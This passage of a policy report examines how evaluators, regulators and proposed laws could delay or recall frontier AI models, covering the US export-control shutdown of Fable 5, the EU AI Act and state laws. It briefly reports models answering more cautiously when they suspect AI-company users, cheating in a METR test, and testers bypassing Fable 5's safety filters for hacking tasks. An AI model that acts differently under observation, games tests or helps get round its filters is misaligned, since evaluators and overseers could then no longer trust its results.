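| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Careless practices and selective reporting of results | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
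| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment and major undisclosed training | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the limited level as a minimum for frontier AI and the moderate level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought the high level might be possible by early 2027 if significant investment began soon. Their example of a limited-level conclusion is that a three-week test found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. That would be a weak basis for certifying the system as safe, but if the same test found working attacks, the evaluator would have a fairly strong case for delay.

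AVERI is also working on the practical obstacles. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot, reported in August, in which AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure computing environment. Google did not see the test questions, and AVERI did not see the model's weights. This setup could stop developers from training models on the questions and evaluators from leaking the weights, but the pilot used a small, older model and tested only for harmful content. Brundage explains in *The Launch of AVERI* that AVERI doesn't want to become the industry's auditor, beyond running pilot projects.

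Tests can also mislead when a model's answers depend on who seems to be asking. Transluce reported in August that frontier models gave somewhat more cautious answers when they inferred that the user worked for an AI company, though the average effect was small. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest forms of AI effectively.

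Evaluators seem well aware that their work cannot establish that a model is safe. METR states that its work gives no such assurance, and Apollo Research's *Our Current Policy Positions* calls evaluations alone insufficient to assure a system's safety. The AI Evaluator Forum letter asks for independence, access, publication and direct contact with boards, but not for a veto. Evaluators do want their findings to influence decisions, though. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if they carry little weight in development decisions.

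### How monitoring boards stop clinical trials

Deciding whether to stop a release takes political judgment as well as technical knowledge. The FRONTIER Act would have verifiers assess whether a model's safeguards are good enough for its expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. They would have to judge how much risk of a disaster is acceptable in exchange for benefits such as a cheaper medicine or a better coding tool, and the staff of an unelected nonprofit like METR have no special claim to make that judgment.

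Medicine deals with a similar problem by separating expert judgment from the final decision. A data and safety monitoring board is a small group of doctors, statisticians and other specialists, independent of the company or agency sponsoring a clinical trial. In a blinded trial, neither patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug, but the board can see the results for each group as they come in. It may recommend continuing, changing or stopping the trial, and the sponsor decides whether to do so.

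In 1989 the board for the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial recommended ending the trial's use of two drugs that doctors were already prescribing to prevent irregular heartbeats after heart attacks. In the published results, 56 of 730 patients taking the drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo. The sponsor, a US government institute, stopped that part of the trial. Without the board, the treating doctors could not have compared the two groups until much later.

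Boards usually agree on stopping rules before they see any data, because the more often they look, the more likely they are to mistake chance for a real effect. If a drug does nothing, a board that looks five times and stops whenever the difference between the groups passes the usual 5% significance test has about a 14% chance of stopping the trial. A common rule, published by the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming in 1979, requires much stronger evidence early on. With five looks, the difference must exceed 4.56 standard errors at the first and 2.04 at the last, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%.

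The sponsor can reject its board's advice, or decide without clear advice. In 2004 the US National Institutes of Health ended a large trial of oestrogen treatment after members of the trial's board disagreed about whether to stop. But a sponsor that ignored a clear warning would have to answer to the ethics committees that approved the trial and, in the United States, to the Food and Drug Administration, which can order the trial to halt. A board's influence probably comes partly from these public powers.

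An AI evaluator could work similarly. A regulator or the developer's board would decide in advance which results should lead to a delay, and the evaluator would report whether a model had produced them. This largely answers the objection about a public mandate, at least when the regulator sets the rule. Writing the rule would be harder than in medicine, because a frontier model has no placebo group and no agreed count of harms. The rule would also have to specify how to count cheating, since that made a large difference in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

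### How a certifier missed the faulty breast implants

Private inspection of dangerous products has a long history. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) traces Germany's TÜV inspection organisations to an 1865 boiler explosion at a brewery, after which more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Some of these organisations are now notified bodies, private certifiers that EU countries authorise to check products. A manufacturer cannot sell a high-risk medical device in the EU without a notified body's certificate, which gives that body something close to a veto.

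That power did not stop Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company, from secretly filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had certified the company's quality system. The EU's Court of Justice recorded in a 2017 judgment that TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, without ever examining the business records or having the implants inspected. Purchase records could have shown that the company was buying too little medical-grade silicone for the number of implants it made. The French regulator discovered the fraud when it inspected the factory in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then about 300,000 women around the world had the implants.

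The manufacturer had deceived its certifier, but the rules made deception easy. The Court of Justice held that certifiers, known as notified bodies, had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, although they had to act once they had evidence of a problem. Manufacturers also chose and paid their certifiers, which gave the certifiers a reason to be lenient. In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ* and *The Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant with dangerous flaws and found certifiers willing to help get it approved.

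Letting developers choose among certifiers makes an unsafe model more likely to pass, even when all the certifiers are honest. Suppose each of five certifiers has a 20% chance of wrongly passing a particular unsafe model, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that could try all five in turn would have a 67% chance of finding one that passed it.

EU legislators responded with stricter rules, which have applied since 2021. Notified bodies must now make unannounced visits at least once every five years and test samples of devices. Experts from the European Commission and other member states help vet the notified bodies, and a manufacturer may not apply to two of them at once for the same assessment. Brundage and colleagues propose comparable protections for AI, including standard contract terms, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers, and a body that supervises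 auditors and can revoke their accreditation. Such rules should make lenient auditors harder to find, but they also reduce auditing capacity. The EU had too few notified bodies to recertify older devices in time, and in 2023 it extended the deadlines to 2027 or 2028. Frontier AI has far fewer qualified evaluators than medical devices do.

### Liability for a wrong call

An evaluator with the power to stop a release could err by clearing a dangerous model or by stopping a safe one. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the model being dangerous, *M* its own loss from the first mistake, and *S* its own loss from the second. If it considered only its own interests, it would stop the release when *p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *S*, or equivalently when *p* > *S* / (*S* + *M*). This threshold is 50% if the two losses are equal but 90% if *S* is nine times *M*, which is much too high when the danger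 is a possible catastrophe.

The breast-implant cases show how unpredictable the losses can be. German courts rejected a patient's claim against TÜV Rheinland, but a Paris appeal court found the company negligent in 2021. The FRONTIER Act would remove most of this uncertainty by making licensed verifiers immune from claims over catastrophes, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Verifiers would still have reason to be careful, because they could lose their licences if models they had verified proved inadequately protected. A verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

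The immunity covers losses from a catastrophe, but its wording does not clearly cover a developer's claim for sales lost because of a false alarm. This gap matters less under the bill than it would if the verifier could stop a release itself, because the Secretary would order the suspension. If a contract gave the verifier a veto, the developer could also promise in it not to sue over decisions made in good faith.

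### Whether staff would still talk

Evaluators depend on employees to tell them things that aren't written down. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators cannot see. Staff would have more reason to do so if a casual remark could delay a launch they had worked on for months. The FRONTIER Act would fine a developer up to $1 million a day for denying access, but this could not force employees to volunteer their doubts.

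This seems a serious objection to giving the embedded team itself a veto. The objection is weaker if the team only reports and someone else decides, although staff would still know who would receive the report. Some employees might talk more freely if they thought it would lead to action. Evaluators can also check what staff tell them against logs and their own tests. The same precaution would have been sensible at the implant factory.

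### Private bodies and public power

A developer can sign a contract that lets a private evaluator veto its releases without raising a constitutional question, but a law that required a private body's approval would raise one. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest. The Court objected that the law gave public power to private parties whose interests might conflict with those of the people they regulated. An auditor hired jointly by the largest AI companies would be in a similar position if the law required smaller rivals to obey it.

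The Court has allowed private bodies to help government agencies when the agencies keep control. It upheld another coal law in 1940 because a public commission supervised the industry boards that proposed prices. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it accepted a private company's role in running a telephone subsidy because the Federal Communications Commission made the final decisions. Workplace safety rules already require some electrical equipment to be certified by private laboratories, whose recognition a federal agency grants and can withdraw.

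A compulsory certificate for frontier models might therefore survive a legal challenge if an agency set the standard, supervised the verifiers and heard appeals from developers who were refused a certificate. A referral is legally safer still, because the evaluator supplies evidence and a public official gives the order. But it can delay a release only if the official has the legal power to order a delay and is willing to use it.

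## What powers do governments have now to hold back a model?

No US statute expressly lets an official delay or block a frontier model because it is dangerous. But in June 2026 the federal government used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and OpenAI limited the release of another at the government's request. The European Commission has had explicit power to restrict or recall models since August but has not publicly used it. Britain tests models only if the developer agrees. China requires companies to register chatbots before offering them to the public.

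| | Who decides | Legal ground | Deadline | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US review before release | The developer, at the government's request | An executive order of June 2026 | Up to 30 days of government access | None in the order |
| US export controls | The Commerce Department | The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Immediate effect; up to 90 days to process a licence application | Inside the department; courts hear only narrow challenges |
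| California and New York | The developer; the attorney general can seek fines | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No waiting period | State courts, against a fine |
| European Union | The European Commission | The AI Act | No fixed length | EU courts |
| United Kingdom | The developer | None | None | Nothing to appeal |
| China | The Cyberspace Administration | Interim measures of 2023 | None in the measures | Administrative review or a lawsuit, at least in principle |

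### A voluntary review in Washington

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The director relies on a classified benchmark of hacking ability, so the order might not cover a model that is dangerous mainly because of the information it can provide about biology.

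The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing these models. A developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days and work with it to choose "trusted partners", organisations that would get the model early to strengthen their own defences. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so if the partners then had the model to themselves for another month, the public would wait about two months. An earlier draft would have allowed 90 days for government access alone, according to Tech Policy Press. Some officials had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines.

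The final text rules out that comparison, stating that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or clearance before release. It also states that the order gives nobody rights they could enforce in court. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the president could not lawfully have created a permit system without a statute, and that courts would have stopped any attempt. On paper, a developer could therefore refuse to share its model, or share it and launch ten days later.

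### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then reportedly bypassed Fable 5's safety filters and got it to perform hacking tasks.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of what happened next. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and Anthropic refused. He said the flaw gave users a working cyber weapon. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow trick that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported Anthropic's view in an open letter.

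At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, in any country, including its own foreign employees. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit that is suing the government for records, puts the deadline at ninety minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone worldwide that evening.

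The department already had an agreement to test Anthropic's models before release, but it did not publish a test result to support the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The government never said that an attack was under way, a situation in which ninety minutes may be reasonable. A senior official told Politico that the order was a last resort after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate, which suggests there was some time to consult.

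The government lifted the restrictions in stages. It first let undisclosed trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had withdrawn the controls after the bureau evaluated what he called the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown.

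Anthropic also made promises in return. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look actively for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models, and that Mythos 5 would go only to approved US organisations. The promise about future models probably matters most here, because it gives officials a say in launches that the June order did not cover. The two sides negotiated it privately, so other developers could not use it to learn what the government would expect of them.

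### Is using a model an export?

Export-control law governs what Americans may send abroad. It also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a single company to get a licence for a particular transaction by sending it an "is informed" letter, without the usual public rulemaking. BIS had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

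Bloomberg published the June letter four days after Anthropic received it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Commerce cited. The first concerns exports for military intelligence in a defined group of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the letter covered foreigners from every country and did not explain what military-intelligence use it was meant to prevent. The second provision fits the case better because it lets agencies set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

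Neither provision settles whether Anthropic exports anything when someone abroad asks its model a question and gets an answer. The user never receives the model's weights or code. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the original source code from it. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories copy models by asking them huge numbers of questions and training on the answers, a practice called distillation. But that is a weak reason to treat an ordinary chat as a deemed export, since the rule excludes object code despite the chance that someone will copy the program.

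Rozenshtein thinks the government has a plausible argument, at least for some outputs. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and that information might include instructions for building an attack tool. This argument would support a ban on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on all use. He also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which its supporters evidently did not think the law already covered.

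Other statutes seem to give the government no stronger authority to hold back a model. The president can restrict dealings with foreigners under emergency sanctions powers, but Congress has barred the use of those powers against "informational materials", which may well include a model's answers. Under the Biden administration, the Commerce Department put model weights on its list of controlled items, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025.

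A developer has few ways to contest an order like this one. It can apply for a licence, and the regulations give the agencies up to 90 days to decide or pass the case to the president. It can normally appeal to the under secretary who runs BIS, but that is awkward when his superior has signed the letter. Congress exempted export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies usually use to challenge federal agencies. In court, a developer would therefore have to argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

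Anthropic did not sue over the order, but one of its customers, the legal software company Legion LegalTech, did. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to strike the order down. Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. No judge ruled on whether the order was lawful. Commerce could send another developer the same kind of letter, and that developer would have to decide whether to obey without knowing whether a court would uphold the order.

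### OpenAI agrees to wait

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had planned to open the model to everyone that day, but instead gave a preview to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited preview. Sam Altman called this "bad news". According to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, the company did not believe that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", but thought that cooperating was the best way to a wider release.

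The wait was short. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The government cited no statute, set no public deadline and issued no order that OpenAI could have appealed. It is unclear what officials did with the extra days or whether they found anything OpenAI had to fix.

The request covered more than timing. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, describes officials deciding which companies could use new models early, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. Records the government later listed in court appear to conflict with that denial. They include 28 emails and letters to AI companies, dated 25 June to 17 September, that identify trusted partners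 "cleared" for access to a model before its release. The first is dated the day before the GPT-5.6 preview, more than a month before the government finished the framework that was supposed to govern such decisions.

### The unpublished framework

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials completed the framework by its deadline at the start of August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Officials decided not to publish it. Most of what the public knows about it comes from people who attended briefings.

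Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the most detail. The framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer does not release) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Several officials would take part, with no single agency in charge. The government asked companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes the tests more relevant to the release but leaves less time to correct a serious fault.

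The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Export-control law has a similar gap, because it generally exempts already published software. Since nobody can recall published weights, the framework's exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds, though it does protect researchers and small companies that depend on open models. The exemption may also have done little harm so far if the strongest models are all closed.

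Developers outside the first meetings could not find out whether the rules applied to them. Fortune (2026) reported complaints from smaller AI companies and quoted Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, who called the process a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". On 9 September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the president to release the text, though their letter accepted that there might be good reasons to withhold parts of it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

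Protect Democracy requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, and sued on 1 September when no agency produced anything. It argued that the executive order classifies only the hacking benchmark, and that the government had already shown the framework to private companies. Later that month the two sides agreed on a narrower list of documents, but on 30 October the government withheld all 30 records, which total 60 pages. The framework is seven pages long. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists the grounds, which include national security, confidential business information and privileged legal advice. The government cited a draft executive order dated 24 May as its legal authority, and withheld that order too. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds in the documents it reviewed.

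Some secrecy is sensible, because a developer that knew the benchmark questions could train its model to do well, or badly, on them. But the government can still publish the thresholds, the timetable and the name of the official who decides. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the government should review frontier models before release, and uses older export rules as her example. For decades those rules set public limits, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its methods of assessment classified, so a company could tell whether it needed a licence without learning how the government broke codes.

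### Is this a licensing system?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, believes the framework is a licensing system in all but name. In the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argued that officials now effectively decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. He also argued that no single step created this system. OpenAI agreed to a voluntary request, but it did so two weeks after seeing what the government had done to Anthropic. Later, in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, Conner (2026) listed what outsiders still did not know about the framework, including which models it covers, who has seen it and whether it stops companies sharing models with other governments.

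Some people on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, said its prediction of an involuntary approval system had come true. Conner still thinks a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but he wants Congress to require disclosure and court review, partly because of the risk of political misuse.

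The word "licensing" could mislead here, because a licence is something a company must have by law, and no law requires one. The public record contains one forced withdrawal and one delayed launch, within a few weeks of each other, and no case of the government permanently refusing a release. Several frontier models have come out since, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials cleared them, asked for changes or paid no attention.

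Whether the arrangement is called a licence matters less than what a developer can do when it disagrees. An applicant who is refused a true licence can usually ask for reasons and appeal. OpenAI had no decision to challenge because it received a request, which it was free to refuse. A developer that did refuse might receive an "is informed" letter, and a court would be unlikely to help before the launch date had passed. The government therefore has considerable power to delay a release, but that power rests on a threat whose legality nobody has tested. It would weaken quickly if a judge ruled that using a model is not an export.

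The government also has limited means of finding out which models deserve a delay. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, cannot block a release and has a budget of $10 million a year. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, and that officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House. Some people told the news agency that closer ties to the White House might bring the centre more money and influence. But those ties would also make it harder for its staff to publish a finding that the administration disliked.

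The newest federal step again relies on the companies. On 3 December, officials met the signatories of the White House Accord, the voluntary pledge from September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January. These commitments give the government no new power over a release.

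### California, New York and Illinois

State legislators have twice tried and failed to ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models. California's legislature passed the first ban in 2024 as part of SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

California's current law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and works mainly through disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. They must publish a report on each new frontier model by the day they release it, and send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours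 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

California's SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a launch, but the attorney general can ask a court to fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation. This makes companies' own commitments partly enforceable, because the state can seek a fine if a developer launches a model that its safety framework required it to delay. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require them for that model. Disputes under this law will generally begin after the launch, as this one did. A developer can also change its commitments if it publishes the change and its reasons, and a $1 million fine is very small compared with the revenue from a frontier model.

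New York came closer to creating a power to block a release. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a biological weapon. The attorney general could have sought fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and could also have asked a judge for an injunction. After hearing both sides, the judge, rather than an official, would have decided whether to stop the release.

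Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after legislators had agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. The rewritten law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the ban on deployment, the only provision under which an American state could have held back a frontier model specifically because of its catastrophic risk. The ban's "unreasonable risk" standard was vague, and a judge would have had to rule on it while experts disagreed, but courts apply similar standards to other dangerous products. The rewritten law also cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, faster than California usually does, and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

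OpenAI groups Illinois's SB 315 with these two laws. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a nonprofit, noted in June that the company wanted Congress to adopt the substance of all three, which it called "recent and pending", and then override the states. OpenAI's blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes the states' ideas as an emerging consensus on safety. That consensus is unlikely to include a state veto over OpenAI's releases, so the Illinois measure probably relies on disclosure and oversight too.

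### What the European Commission can order

The EU's AI Act is the clearest example of a law that lets a democratic government hold back a general-purpose model. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

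The Commission acts through its AI Office and would normally go through several steps before it restricted a model.

1. It asks the developer for documents and information.
2. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer has complied, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. A panel of scientists can prompt an evaluation by issuing a formal alert.
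3. It can open a "structured dialogue", in which the developer may offer to fix the problem. The Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the case.
4. It can request measures, which include reducing the risk, restricting the model's availability in the EU, and withdrawing or recalling it.

Under the Act, the Commission can demand that a developer reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restricting or recalling a model omits this condition and requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. The Commission might therefore try to skip the evaluation in an emergency, although EU courts would still expect the response to be proportionate. Except in urgent cases, the developer has at least ten working days to reply before a measure applies.

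A developer that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's General Court, but the decision stays in force unless the court suspends it. This gives a developer far more protection than Anthropic had in June, when it learned of the order 90 minutes before it had to comply.

The process is better suited to recalling a model than to delaying its release. The Act does not require the Commission's approval before a release, and the Commission would struggle to request documents, consult the member states and run an evaluation in the two weeks that many evaluators get. Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, promise to send the AI Office a safety report by the time they release a model, or in some cases up to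 15 working days later. The office may therefore first read about a danger on launch day. Its powers also apply only within the EU, so an attacker elsewhere could still use a model withdrawn there.

No order to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model under the Act has become public since August. The Commission has instead obtained access by negotiation. PPC Land reports that the Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos on 1 June, two months before it could have fined the company for refusing. The Commission's main proposal to amend the Act, the Digital Omnibus of November 2025, aimed chiefly to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It did not change the August date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models.

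European regulators have used privacy law to take AI products off a national market. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks while it added privacy notices and age checks. As in the Fable case, the regulator used a law written for another purpose because that law let it act immediately. But the Italian authority published its reasons and the conditions for lifting the order, so OpenAI and the public knew what the company had to change.

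### Britain's requests and China's register

The UK government created its AI Security Institute in 2023 without giving it legal powers. The institute is part of a government department and tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, but the institute still needs developers' consent to test their models.

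For some time, the British institute could rely on developers' consent to test models, including Anthropic's June models. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model in September, raising fears in Britain that the US government would become the only one to review frontier AI. The American framework may have influenced Anthropic's decision, because US officials now help choose who sees a covered model early. Axios could not establish whether foreign governments qualify as trusted partners, and while the framework remains secret, the British cannot tell whether Anthropic was free to submit the model. The institute has about eight times CAISI's budget, but this is of little use without access to the model.

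In China, a company must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, before launching a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Officials can delay a public launch under these interim measures, which took effect in August 2023, by not accepting the registration. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, describes this as a veto over which AI products Chinese citizens can use and what those products may say. That seems fair, because the assessment is largely about content. Under the accompanying technical standard, companies test whether a model refuses forbidden questions, and the list of risks they must check for begins with threats to state power and the socialist system. Officials may therefore stop a chatbot that criticises the government but miss one that is good at hacking.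 The measures also exempt research and internal use, so a Chinese company can build a dangerous model and have its own staff use it without registering.

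## How would proposed laws let a government block a release?

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export law to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 because Congress had never specified when an official may stop a frontier model for being dangerous. OpenAI had published a proposal for such a law in the first days of June, two House members had released a draft bill the same week, and Anthropic had published its own proposal two days before it received the order.

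Anthropic proposed the *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) and in October sent members of Congress a draft bill, described in Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) sets out a plan that relies on CAISI, the government's testing centre. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would license private verifiers, would give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published its blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), in August.

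| Proposal | Models covered | Who tests, and for what | Who can refuse | Ground for refusal | Penalties | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June | Over 10<sup>25</sup> operations, from developers with over $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | The developer and an independent evaluator: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, automated research | An agency, perhaps only through a court | One of four listed violations | Fines that rise with global revenue | Overridden only by an equally strong federal law |
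| Anthropic's draft bill, October | The most powerful models | The developer and registered evaluators: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent danger of over 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Not reported | Overridden on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The most capable models | CAISI and the developer: hacking, weapons, loss of control, self-improvement | Nobody but the developer | None | Liability for severe harm; other penalties unspecified | Overridden on the same risks |
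| FRONTIER Act | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Licensed verifiers, for the very largest developers: weapons, autonomous attacks, loss of control | The Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Up to $10 million per violation per day for defying an order | No new state duties on disclosure, audits or incident reports |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | The Department of Energy: loss of control, weapons and other dangers | Nobody, if the developer takes part in testing | Failure to take part | At least $1 million a day | No override |
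| ARI's blueprint | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations, from developers spending $100 million a year on training | Government examiners: five risk areas, including loss of control and manipulation | Senior officials for 72 hours, then a court | Substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm | Left to the statute | States may go further |

The different computing thresholds hardly matter for the leading companies, whose newest models probably exceed all of them. They will matter more as training becomes cheaper and smaller companies can build dangerous models below the threshold. ARI wants the regulator to adjust the threshold as this happens. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the act would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it. Congress would therefore have to pass another law to cover the smaller companies.

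### Anthropic's three positions

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay that accompanied the June framework, Amodei argued that the government should block or reverse the release of a model that fell short of high safety standards, much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground an aircraft. Under his proposal, either an agency or government-authorised private bodies could do the testing.

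The framework works rather differently from aircraft certification. A manufacturer has to show the FAA that a new design meets the rules before airlines can fly it. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer would test its model, engage at least one independent evaluator and publish the results, but would not need permission to release the model. In the version that gives an agency power to intervene, the agency would look for one of four violations:

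1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not qualified or independent enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

The agency could then seek a fine, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. These remedies are better suited to recalling a model than to delaying its release, because the agency might first read about a danger on launch day, as in the EU, and the ban would apply to the developer's next model. Reports every six months would give some earlier warning, since they would also cover riskier models that the company used only internally.

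Anthropic offers these powers as options for legislators, along with several limits. One limit would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. The company had reason to worry about hostile officials, since the Pentagon had banned it in February. But if a qualified private evaluator with enough time and access found the risk acceptable, and the developer agreed, the agency could not block the release even if government scientists disagreed. The evaluator could not stop a release itself under this option.

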